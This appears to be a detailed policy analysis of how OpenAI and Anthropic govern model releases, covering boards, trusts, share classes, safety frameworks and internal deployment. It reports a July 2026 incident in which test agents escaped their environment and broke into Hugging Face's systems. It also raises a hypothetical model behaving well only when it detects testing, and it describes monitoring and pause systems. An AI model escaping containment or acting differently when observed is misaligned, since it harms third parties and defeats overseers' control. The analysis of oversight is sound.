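Under clause 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own Class N rights. This gives the attorney general time to examine the change and go to court, but no veto. The clause does not require notice before the company releases a model, however dangerous. Clause 18 requires senior company staff to be available to meet the attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.

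### A dispute over a release, from committee to court

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI finishes a model whose test results fall within its risk limits. The committee suspects the model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested, and orders a two-month delay. Executives expect the delay to cost $3 billion and want to launch.

Clause 11 clearly allows the committee's order. The executives might ask the company's board for support, but the board is not allowed to consider the $3 billion. The board could argue that a launch would serve the mission or that the disagreement isn't about safety. The argument about the mission shouldn't matter, because the approval right belongs to the committee, but the argument about safety might, because the memorandum does not define "safety and security issues".

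If the company launches anyway, it breaks its contract with the Foundation, which can sue it or replace its directors. But nine of the 11 members of the Foundation's board are also directors of the company, so they would be deciding whether to sue a company they run or dismiss themselves. They could instead side with the executives and weaken the committee. They would have to notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but there is no minimum notice period, and they might not have to give any notice before replacing its members.

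The attorney general could then intervene, but would first have to find out. Under clause 24, disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general could also accuse the Foundation's directors of breaching their duties to the charity, as could Delaware's attorney general. Neither can stop a launch without a court order, which they might have to obtain within days.

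The nonprofit structure gives public officials a good chance of enforcing the committee's refusal to approve a launch, but a poor chance of blocking a launch the committee has approved. If the committee had refused approval, the judge's task would be fairly simple, because the case would depend on what the contract says and not on how dangerous the model is. It would be much harder if the committee had approved a launch that the attorney general considered reckless, because the attorney general would have to prove that the committee's members had betrayed the mission or been grossly careless, while the company's own experts testified that the model was safe.

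A court could order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's own computers, but it could not undo harm the model had already caused. People put at risk by the launch would have little chance of enforcing the memorandum themselves, because only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to it.

### How OpenAI has kept its promises

The most detailed check on these promises comes from opponents of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) published an audit in September, written by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The audit found no clear breach of the 20 commitments it examined. It rated five as kept and eight as presumably kept because nothing public suggests otherwise. It called three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the resources that the company owes the Foundation, and the independence of the company's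 directors. The other four were partly kept, uncertain or not yet due.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said, according to the audit. He said the committee's requests for more information had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. He was under oath, but he was describing work he was responsible for. OpenAI has not said which models he meant or how long the delays lasted, so outsiders cannot judge whether the committee stopped something dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

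The committee has the final say on releases, including that of a model called Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI rated Astra its first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and it released the model within days. The rating meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

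Later that month, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, as Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*. If the committee ordered this, it would be the clearest known use of the halt power, but the executives may equally have made the decision themselves.

Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was expected around the anniversary of the recapitalisation, in late October 2026, according to the audit. On November 10, the latest entries in OpenAI's *Recent news* included new models but no mission report. OpenAI may have published it elsewhere, and the memorandum sets no exact date. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain which decisions need the committee's approval and when the committee has refused or delayed one, but Clause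 17 does not require either.

### The people on the boards

OpenAI says the two boards overlap so that the mission and commercial success "advance together" and to avoid "fragmented governance". Overlap could help, since directors who never see the business may not know what to ask, and two hostile boards could paralyse a company in an emergency. But the Foundation's power over the company matters most when the two disagree, and directors who sit on both boards are badly placed to use it in those cases. OpenAI's remedy, in clause 21, is annual training on their duties, which the company's own compliance chief helps to deliver.

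By the audit's count, six of the ten directors serving before September also had business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, banks that are OpenAI customers. Altman has personal investments worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review. OpenAI describes every director except Altman as independent, and under clause 15 the company's board decides who qualifies.

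Most of these ties would not be a concern at an ordinary company, and a bank that buys chatbots does not obviously profit from an unsafe launch. But under clause 8, directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests without having to give up their own, so the clause does not fully separate commercial interests from safety decisions.

Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board. It still had none when the audit appeared. On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop a standard method of training language models at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that this barely met the requirement. But the clause refers to "one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which suggests that OpenAI meant to move an existing director off the company's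 board. Delaware asked only for two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, and the Foundation now has them.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the Safety and Security Committee because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but it is still almost impossible for outsiders to verify the committee's own work.

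The committee's members are part-time directors, and the audit found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to run its grant programmes, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization", even though the Foundation is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety.

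The Foundation could fix this itself. Clause 13 requires the company to lend it staff and resources free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. A committee with ten engineers could rerun the tests it cares about instead of relying on the company's summary. If the Foundation still has no staff, it is most likely because its directors have not asked for any.

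OpenAI has answered its critics mostly by tightening the company's own controls. In November 2026 it announced a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. It also invited four outside organisations to examine its safeguards from inside the company, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Neither step gives the committee its own staff, though both may well prevent accidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

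The first serious test of OpenAI's new governance structure came in July 2026, when AI agents that it was evaluating escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The audit reconstructs who knew what from press reports and both companies' disclosures. A team at OpenAI noticed unusual activity among test agents in May but did not understand its significance. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". An internal server crashed on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests on July 7. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, after reporting it to law enforcement. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

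The staff who dealt with the warning in June and whoever approved the restart in July were best placed to prevent the break-in. They had the evidence, even if it looked less alarming then than it does now. The company was not running its monitors of model reasoning on these tests.

OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the June warning before the break-in. Under the memorandum, Kolter is entitled to the information that the company shares with its board, so he had no automatic right to hear about the warning if executives did not take it to the board. The attorneys general had even less assurance of being told, because the memorandum provides for quarterly meetings but not for prompt reports of incidents.

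The committee's best-defined power, halting a release under Clause 11, would not have helped much either, because OpenAI had not released these models. Clause 9 also covers "model development", so the committee may have been able to stop the tests, but that depends on a contract the public can't read. A charity that oversees only releases will miss accidents that happen during training, testing or internal deployment.

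Not For Private Gain argues that the incident was foreseeable and raises doubts about whether OpenAI puts its mission first. The evidence for the first claim is strong, since staff had several warnings over two months. The second is harder to establish, because the mission-only rule governs directors' reasons for their decisions, and there is no public evidence that any director made a decision about these tests before July 16. Engineers can also miss a warning for reasons unrelated to revenue. As far as outsiders can tell, the failure was in how warnings were passed to people with the authority to act on them, which rules about whose interests directors may consider do not fix.

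OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August it paused many of its training and testing workloads until they met stricter security standards, and promised to update its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It later disclosed several other incidents. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company now contains and monitors models from training onwards.

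### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, when its valuation was $852 billion. In August its finance chief told employees it would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to the audit. By September 12 the company had decided to delay the listing, as Huo (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*.

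A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors as long as it held its Class N shares, however many ordinary shares the company sold. Under clause 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to weaken the Class N rights or, with some exceptions, to issue stock that carries a vote on directors. A listing that did none of these things might not require notice to the attorney general. The Foundation's directors can also choose to give up the Class N shares, though clause 19 would probably require them to give 21 days' notice first.

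The committee's approval right is less secure because it comes from a contract, not from the shares. California must receive a copy of any material amendment, but the memorandum does not give the attorney general the right to reject it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the approval right would remain in force after a stock market listing.

A stock market listing would help public oversight in some ways. Listed companies must tell investors about events that could significantly affect the share price, and a halt to a flagship model would often be one. The public might then learn of delays that now become known only through court testimony.

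A public listing would also make the financial loss from a halt immediate. If news of a halt knocked 2% off the value of an $852 billion company, stockholders would lose $17 billion. The Foundation's share of that loss would be close to $4 billion, since new investment has probably reduced its stake to about 22%. Employees with shares would lose money too. In 2023 they forced the board to reverse a decision that threatened a share sale, and after a listing shares would trade every weekday.

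## A trust that elects the board: Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation gains financially from the launches whose safety it oversees. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to avoid that conflict by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of the company's directors. The trust's five members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

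As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is allowed to put safety ahead of profit, but ordinary stockholders could elect directors who won't. The trust exists to prevent that. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far outside it.

The trust's power comes from a special kind of stock, Class T, which Anthropic created during a funding round in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the trust's design as lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust gained its board seats gradually. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes in a review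 of the trust's influence.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in late October 2026, when the fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

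The company must also warn the trust before it takes certain major steps. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the sale of a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter shortly before it went public. The warning gives trustees time to raise the matter with the directors they elected. Trustees have also received the company's reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release.

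Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, set the research budget or order anyone to stop a release. To stop a release, they have to persuade the directors or replace them. They cannot tell a director how to vote, because directors must use their own judgment. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a launch directly.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic published its plans for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above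 IPO price* (2026) reports that they closed at just over $97.

Investors who bought them got Class A stock, one of five classes described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The table draws on that document and Lichtenberg's account of it.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
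| E | Employees, except the founders | Only on a few matters | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | None |

Class F is new. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and the purpose was to protect them from outside stockholders, The Information reported in August in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The seven founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Ben Mann, another co-founder, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

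If the founders proposed three directors and every Class A share were voted against them, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. In practice their margin would be wider, because each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together these make up roughly 9% of all Anthropic's shares, and voting them would bring the founders to about 55% or more of the vote.

Those votes elect only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four with its single Class T share, and the founders would have no vote in that election even if they owned every other share.

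The founders' power also depends on agreement among them. If a majority of them cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, it is voted in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A proposal that 60% of those votes support would then pass with 60% overall. A serious quarrel among the founders would therefore give investors control of general stockholder votes, though not of the trust's four seats.

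Class F disappears if the group has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The founders can also choose to give up control ten years after the listing. The trust would continue, and according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would then divide into three groups whose terms end in different years, so that a new owner couldn't quickly replace it.

But investors can put pressure on a company without voting. Google's stock carries no votes, but Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A delay for safety reasons could make Anthropic miss such a target. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The trustees would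 lose no money of their own, but the directors they elected would have to replace the lost funding.

### When the directors and the founders disagree

Suppose all seven seats are filled and Anthropic has a new model ready. The four directors elected by the trust want two more months of testing, while the three elected by the founders want to launch.

If the question reaches the board, the vote is four to three for delay, and the chief executive has to comply. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them here, because stockholders don't decide on releases and the Class F share carries no power to remove the trust's directors. The founders can launch only if they change the mind of one of the four.

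Suppose one of those four sides with the founders, and the board votes four to three to launch. The trustees think this is reckless and want to replace that director, but their chances depend on which of the four it is.

One of the trust's four directors is "designated", according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trust nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can replace the other three without an employee vote.

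If the director who defies the trust is one of the other three, the trustees can appoint a replacement, which changes the board's majority. If it is the designated director, the committee can object. The new director then joins the board and can vote for the delay if employees support the trust, but the launch goes ahead if they support the designated director. The trust therefore firmly controls three of the seven seats, and in a serious dispute the employees may decide who holds the fourth. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

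Employees' votes would be hard to predict. Some of Anthropic's researchers have said publicly that they think AI could kill everyone, and they understand the models better than any trustee does. But many employees own shares, as OpenAI's staff did when they forced Sam Altman's return in 2023. A vote on one director is at least more orderly than a threat of mass resignation, and employees could vote for caution without giving up their jobs.

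The trustees could win the vote and still not get their way. If the chief executive ignored the board, its majority could dismiss him, but the founders might leave and take hundreds of researchers with them. Anthropic's charter cannot prevent such departures, just as OpenAI's could not.

The trustees might also act too late to stop a model's release. A company can release a model within days of finishing its tests, but the trustees would first have to learn of the dispute, then find a new director and possibly wait for employees to vote.

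It is also uncertain whether the board would be asked about releasing a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to leave that decision to the board. The directors could claim the decision for themselves, but only if they knew it had to be made.

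### Can stockholders get rid of the trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats on the board. The trust was an experiment, and the company wanted a way to fix it if it went wrong.

Anthropic did not say how large the majority had to be. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust had any real power. If a few big investors could abolish it, trustees would hesitate to do anything those investors disliked. He wrote that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could act against their wishes.

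More details have come out since, but they don't fit together neatly:

| When | What it would take to change or end the trust |
|---|---|
| 2023 | An unspecified supermajority of stockholders |
| From November 2025 | 85% of the voting power, or a separate route that required 75% of the founders' voting stock |
| Early October 2026 | No way for stockholders to overrule the trust in the charter itself |
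| Late October 2026 | A vote of 85% of ordinary stockholders, or a decision by the trust to give up its role with the board's approval |

The figures for November 2025 are the least reliable because they come from Longterm Wiki (2026), whose machine-generated summary of an earlier charter may leave out further conditions on the founders' route. By October 2026, loops found that the charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of other stockholders agreed. Any way of removing the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The 85% in the last row comes from 凤凰网, which cites TechCrunch's report on the listing documents. Stokel-Walker, writing on the day of the listing, says only that changing the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

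The effect of the 85% threshold depends on whether the total includes the founders' Class F votes. If it does, nobody can abolish the trust without the founders, because everyone else has at most 49.9% of the votes. But the founders could abolish it with the support of only about 70% of the Class A votes.

If the 85% refers to Class A shares alone, the founders' special votes don't count, but their ordinary shares do. Suppose they own 12% of Class A, which is plausible because Amazon's and Google's stock is in another class. If the founders voted to keep the trust, about 97% of the remaining shares would have to vote against the trust. If they owned more than 15%, the founders could block the change on their own.

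On either reading, Stein-Perlman's original worry about investors now looks much weaker, because outside stockholders have almost no chance of abolishing the trust while the founders support it. The trustees have more reason to worry about the founders turning against them, especially if the 85% includes Class F votes.

Some scholars think investors need a way out of such arrangements. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) examines the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose parent company gave independent guardians power to protect the brand's social mission. The paper concludes that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. It suggests that this danger may explain why Anthropic gave investors what the paper calls a "kill switch". Fortune (2026) reports that the scholars prefer Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's but do not think Anthropic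 has solved the underlying conflict.

Trustees can make bad decisions, and a kill switch guards against one that would ruin Anthropic for no benefit. But investors would be most tempted to use it when the trustees were blocking something profitable, whether or not the trustees were right. A threshold of 85% seems a reasonable compromise, since it would let investors remove trustees who nearly everyone thought had failed, but not those who had merely cost investors a lot of money.

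Neither the agreement that governs the trust nor another on how stockholders vote had been published by early October. loops said Anthropic might release them as part of the listing, and argued that the public should be able to see who controls increasingly powerful models. The trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which could limit whom the trustees may appoint. Publishing both agreements would answer most questions about the trust's legal powers, but it would not reveal what the trustees discuss or what advice they give.

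### How independent is the trust?

The strongest evidence of the trustees' independence is that they would lose no money if news of a delay lowered Anthropic's share price. At the first day's closing price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $23 billion, so a 2% drop would cost each founder about $470 million on paper. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but each would still lose more than $90 million on the part they intend to keep.

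The financial rule covers the trustees, but not necessarily the directors they elect. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust who also ran the software company Confluent, resigned in May 2026. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. If so, he was right to resign, but his case also shows that having disinterested trustees does not guarantee that the directors will be disinterested.

Anthropic defends the founders' extra votes by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", KSL reports. They started the company because of concerns about safety, while an investor who bought shares last week may care only about next quarter's revenue. Class F also lets the founders keep their influence while giving away nearly all their shares, so it could weaken their financial motives over time. But the extra votes protect them from investors who think they are being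 reckless as well as from those who want quick returns.

The founders also helped choose the first five trustees. Anthropic says that its board chose them after a year-long search for people of good character who understood the risks of AI. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Anthropic could have asked a university, a court or a public official to nominate some of the trustees.

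Because trustees now choose their successors, the founders' direct influence should fade. Anthropic announced in June that the trust had appointed Bernanke. But a group that elects its own members tends to choose people it already knows and agrees with, and the public has no way to remove a trustee who does the job badly. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Members of the public cannot, and no public official has a role like the one two attorneys general have at OpenAI. Anthropic has separated the choice of directors from commercial interests more than OpenAI has, but it has given the public less oversight.

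Mowshowitz also objects that the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four named in October is best known for work on AI safety. This may not be a serious weakness, because trustees mostly have to judge people, and a former central banker has experience making unpopular decisions under pressure. But without their own technical advisers, the trustees will struggle to decide who is right if the company's researchers disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

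Empty seats have weakened the trust more clearly than any of this. When Kreps left in May, the trust's directors went from four of seven to three of six, about a month after becoming a majority. The seat was still vacant in late October. Before the listing, the charter let the chief executive break ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So if the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a release that summer and the other three had disagreed, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter.

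The trust's main job is to elect directors, but it entered the final weeks before the largest stock market listing in history with one of its four board seats unfilled. Good directors are hard to find, particularly for a company that does business with so much of the technology industry, and a hasty appointment could do more damage than a vacancy. Requiring the trustees to name a temporary director within, say, 60 days would make such vacancies much less harmful.

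The trust's power over the board also allowed a founder to join the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice of the designated director. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt from that rule. According to KSL, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

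Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plans. Its president has both a personal stake in the company and a say in whether the trust's choice goes to a vote. She knows the company well, so she can probably help find suitable directors, and the committee can only send a dispute to employees, not settle it. Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest by having her step aside whenever the committee considers the designated seat. The company's safety and risk committee, by contrast, consisted in late October of two directors elected by the trust, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

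### Has the trust ever affected a release?

There is no well-documented case of the trust stopping, delaying or changing the release of a model. The trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, because trustees can replace directors. The summary of *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says that the trust can stop company decisions but does not say that it has done so.

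There is better evidence of influence for OpenAI's committee, because its chair testified under oath. Anthropic's trustees may have had a similar influence in private. They see reports on new models, and they choose most of the board, which gives the chief executive good reason to listen to their concerns. But outsiders cannot tell whether the trust quietly prevents mistakes or approves of everything the company does.

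In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which would have been a natural occasion for the trustees to object. The company's practice was to consult them on changes to its safety policy, but anything they said about this one has stayed private. The directors they had elected were not yet a majority, so the trustees might not have been able to prevent the change even if they had objected.

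Now that Anthropic is a listed company, the trust would find it harder to use its main power in secret. American securities rules generally require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days. If the trustees removed a director over a disputed launch, the public would quickly learn of the departure, though not necessarily the reason.

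## Who inside a company can stop a model

Anthropic's trustees and the members of OpenAI's safety committee do their oversight work part-time. By the time they hear about a new model, employees have usually tested it and judged its safeguards, and they may have picked a release date. Each company's safety framework sets out which employees can hold the model back.

### OpenAI's route from test to release

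OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one. Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, a second report describes the ways it could cause severe harm, how well the planned protections work and how much risk remains.

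Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI managers. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can ask for more tests. But it only makes recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision and can do so without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair.

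If Altman overrules the group, it has no right of appeal under the framework. The board can reverse his decision, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but somebody has to tell them about the disagreement. Giving one person the final decision makes it clear who is responsible, but that person is also responsible for revenue.

OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about its cyber capability. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of capability. It confirmed that rating and then released the model on September 3 with stronger protections against harmful use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

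Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text specifies none. OpenAI did slow down in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and tightened the isolation and monitoring of Astra.

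Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising these measures when it should have written them down in advance. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but had not done so when it rated Astra Critical. The measures may have been good, but a company that writes its safety standard while a nearly finished model awaits release has a strong incentive to write one the model can pass.

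### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's development and release can go ahead. The officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. Under this policy, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

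A new model can easily appear between two of these reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving such releases. Anthropic gave that job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, in October 2024. As long as a founder holds it, both people who approve a release own stock worth billions of dollars.

The trustees have a direct veto in one case. Anthropic may argue that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. If this argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis, plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. But the policy does not specify who judges how big a role the argument played, and the executives who want to proceed will often be the ones making the argument. The board can also change the policy without the trust's consent, as long as it consults the trust first.

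OpenAI has a similar rule with different protections. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more careful than the competitor. OpenAI's framework does not require approval from anyone outside management.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. One of the company's governance bodies must accept the safety case before general release. An earlier version named several of these bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. The framework does not identify one person who makes the final decision, so outsiders know less about who is responsible than they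 do at OpenAI or Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who judges the safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, in a Risk Report | A company governance body |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body |
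| Who can overrule them | The board and the Foundation's safety committee | The board, and in one case the trust | Alphabet's management and board |
| Internal use | Covers major new agents | Review before deployment | Covers large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |

Executives sometimes use their power to hold back a model. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it matters whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He describes Anthropic's own steps as voluntary,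 so the company can also reverse them. A pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training new models or using them internally.

### Internal deployment

Unlike a public release, internal use of a new model may have no set date and need no one's approval, because engineers can start working with the model as soon as it is useful. The risks can be just as serious, since the model may have access to the company's code, its security systems and the training of the next model.

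OpenAI's framework applies to important new agents even if only its own staff will use them. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against acting on its own in harmful ways before large-scale internal use, and a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review process before internal deployment. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, its policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis. The public therefore learns about the most dangerous internal models after the company has begun using them. Later Risk Reports must explain how Anthropic decided to deploy such models internally and whether those decisions still look reasonable.

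Even these rules would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during tests that staff had decided not to stop. OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to a probable breach of a critical security boundary. Automated monitors check for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting them. If a critical boundary has probably been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

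A rule that lets staff stop a model without first proving that something is wrong may prevent more accidents than any power the board has. A fast-moving agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, and a committee of part-time directors would need days to act. The rule will work only if nobody punishes staff for false alarms, which will be common and will sometimes interrupt expensive training runs.

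### Three lines of defence

Banks have a similar problem, because the people who make loans may earn bonuses on loans that later fail. Many use a structure called the three lines of defence. The staff who make the loans are the first line and are responsible for the risks they take. The second line is a separate risk department that sets limits and challenges loans that look too risky. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board, so the chief executive cannot filter what they find.

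Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies this risk management model to AI developers. Research and product teams would form the first line, specialists in risk, law and compliance the second, and internal audit the third. Schuett argues that dividing the work this way would expose risks that nobody is handling and help directors oversee management.

In 2013, after the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. An AI developer that copied the banks' structure could have the same problem.

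OpenAI's second line is the hardest to assess. *The Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. That could bring more expertise to each risk, and a single head of safety can still consider all the risks together. These staff members' independence depends largely on whether Jain can go to the board when Altman disagrees.

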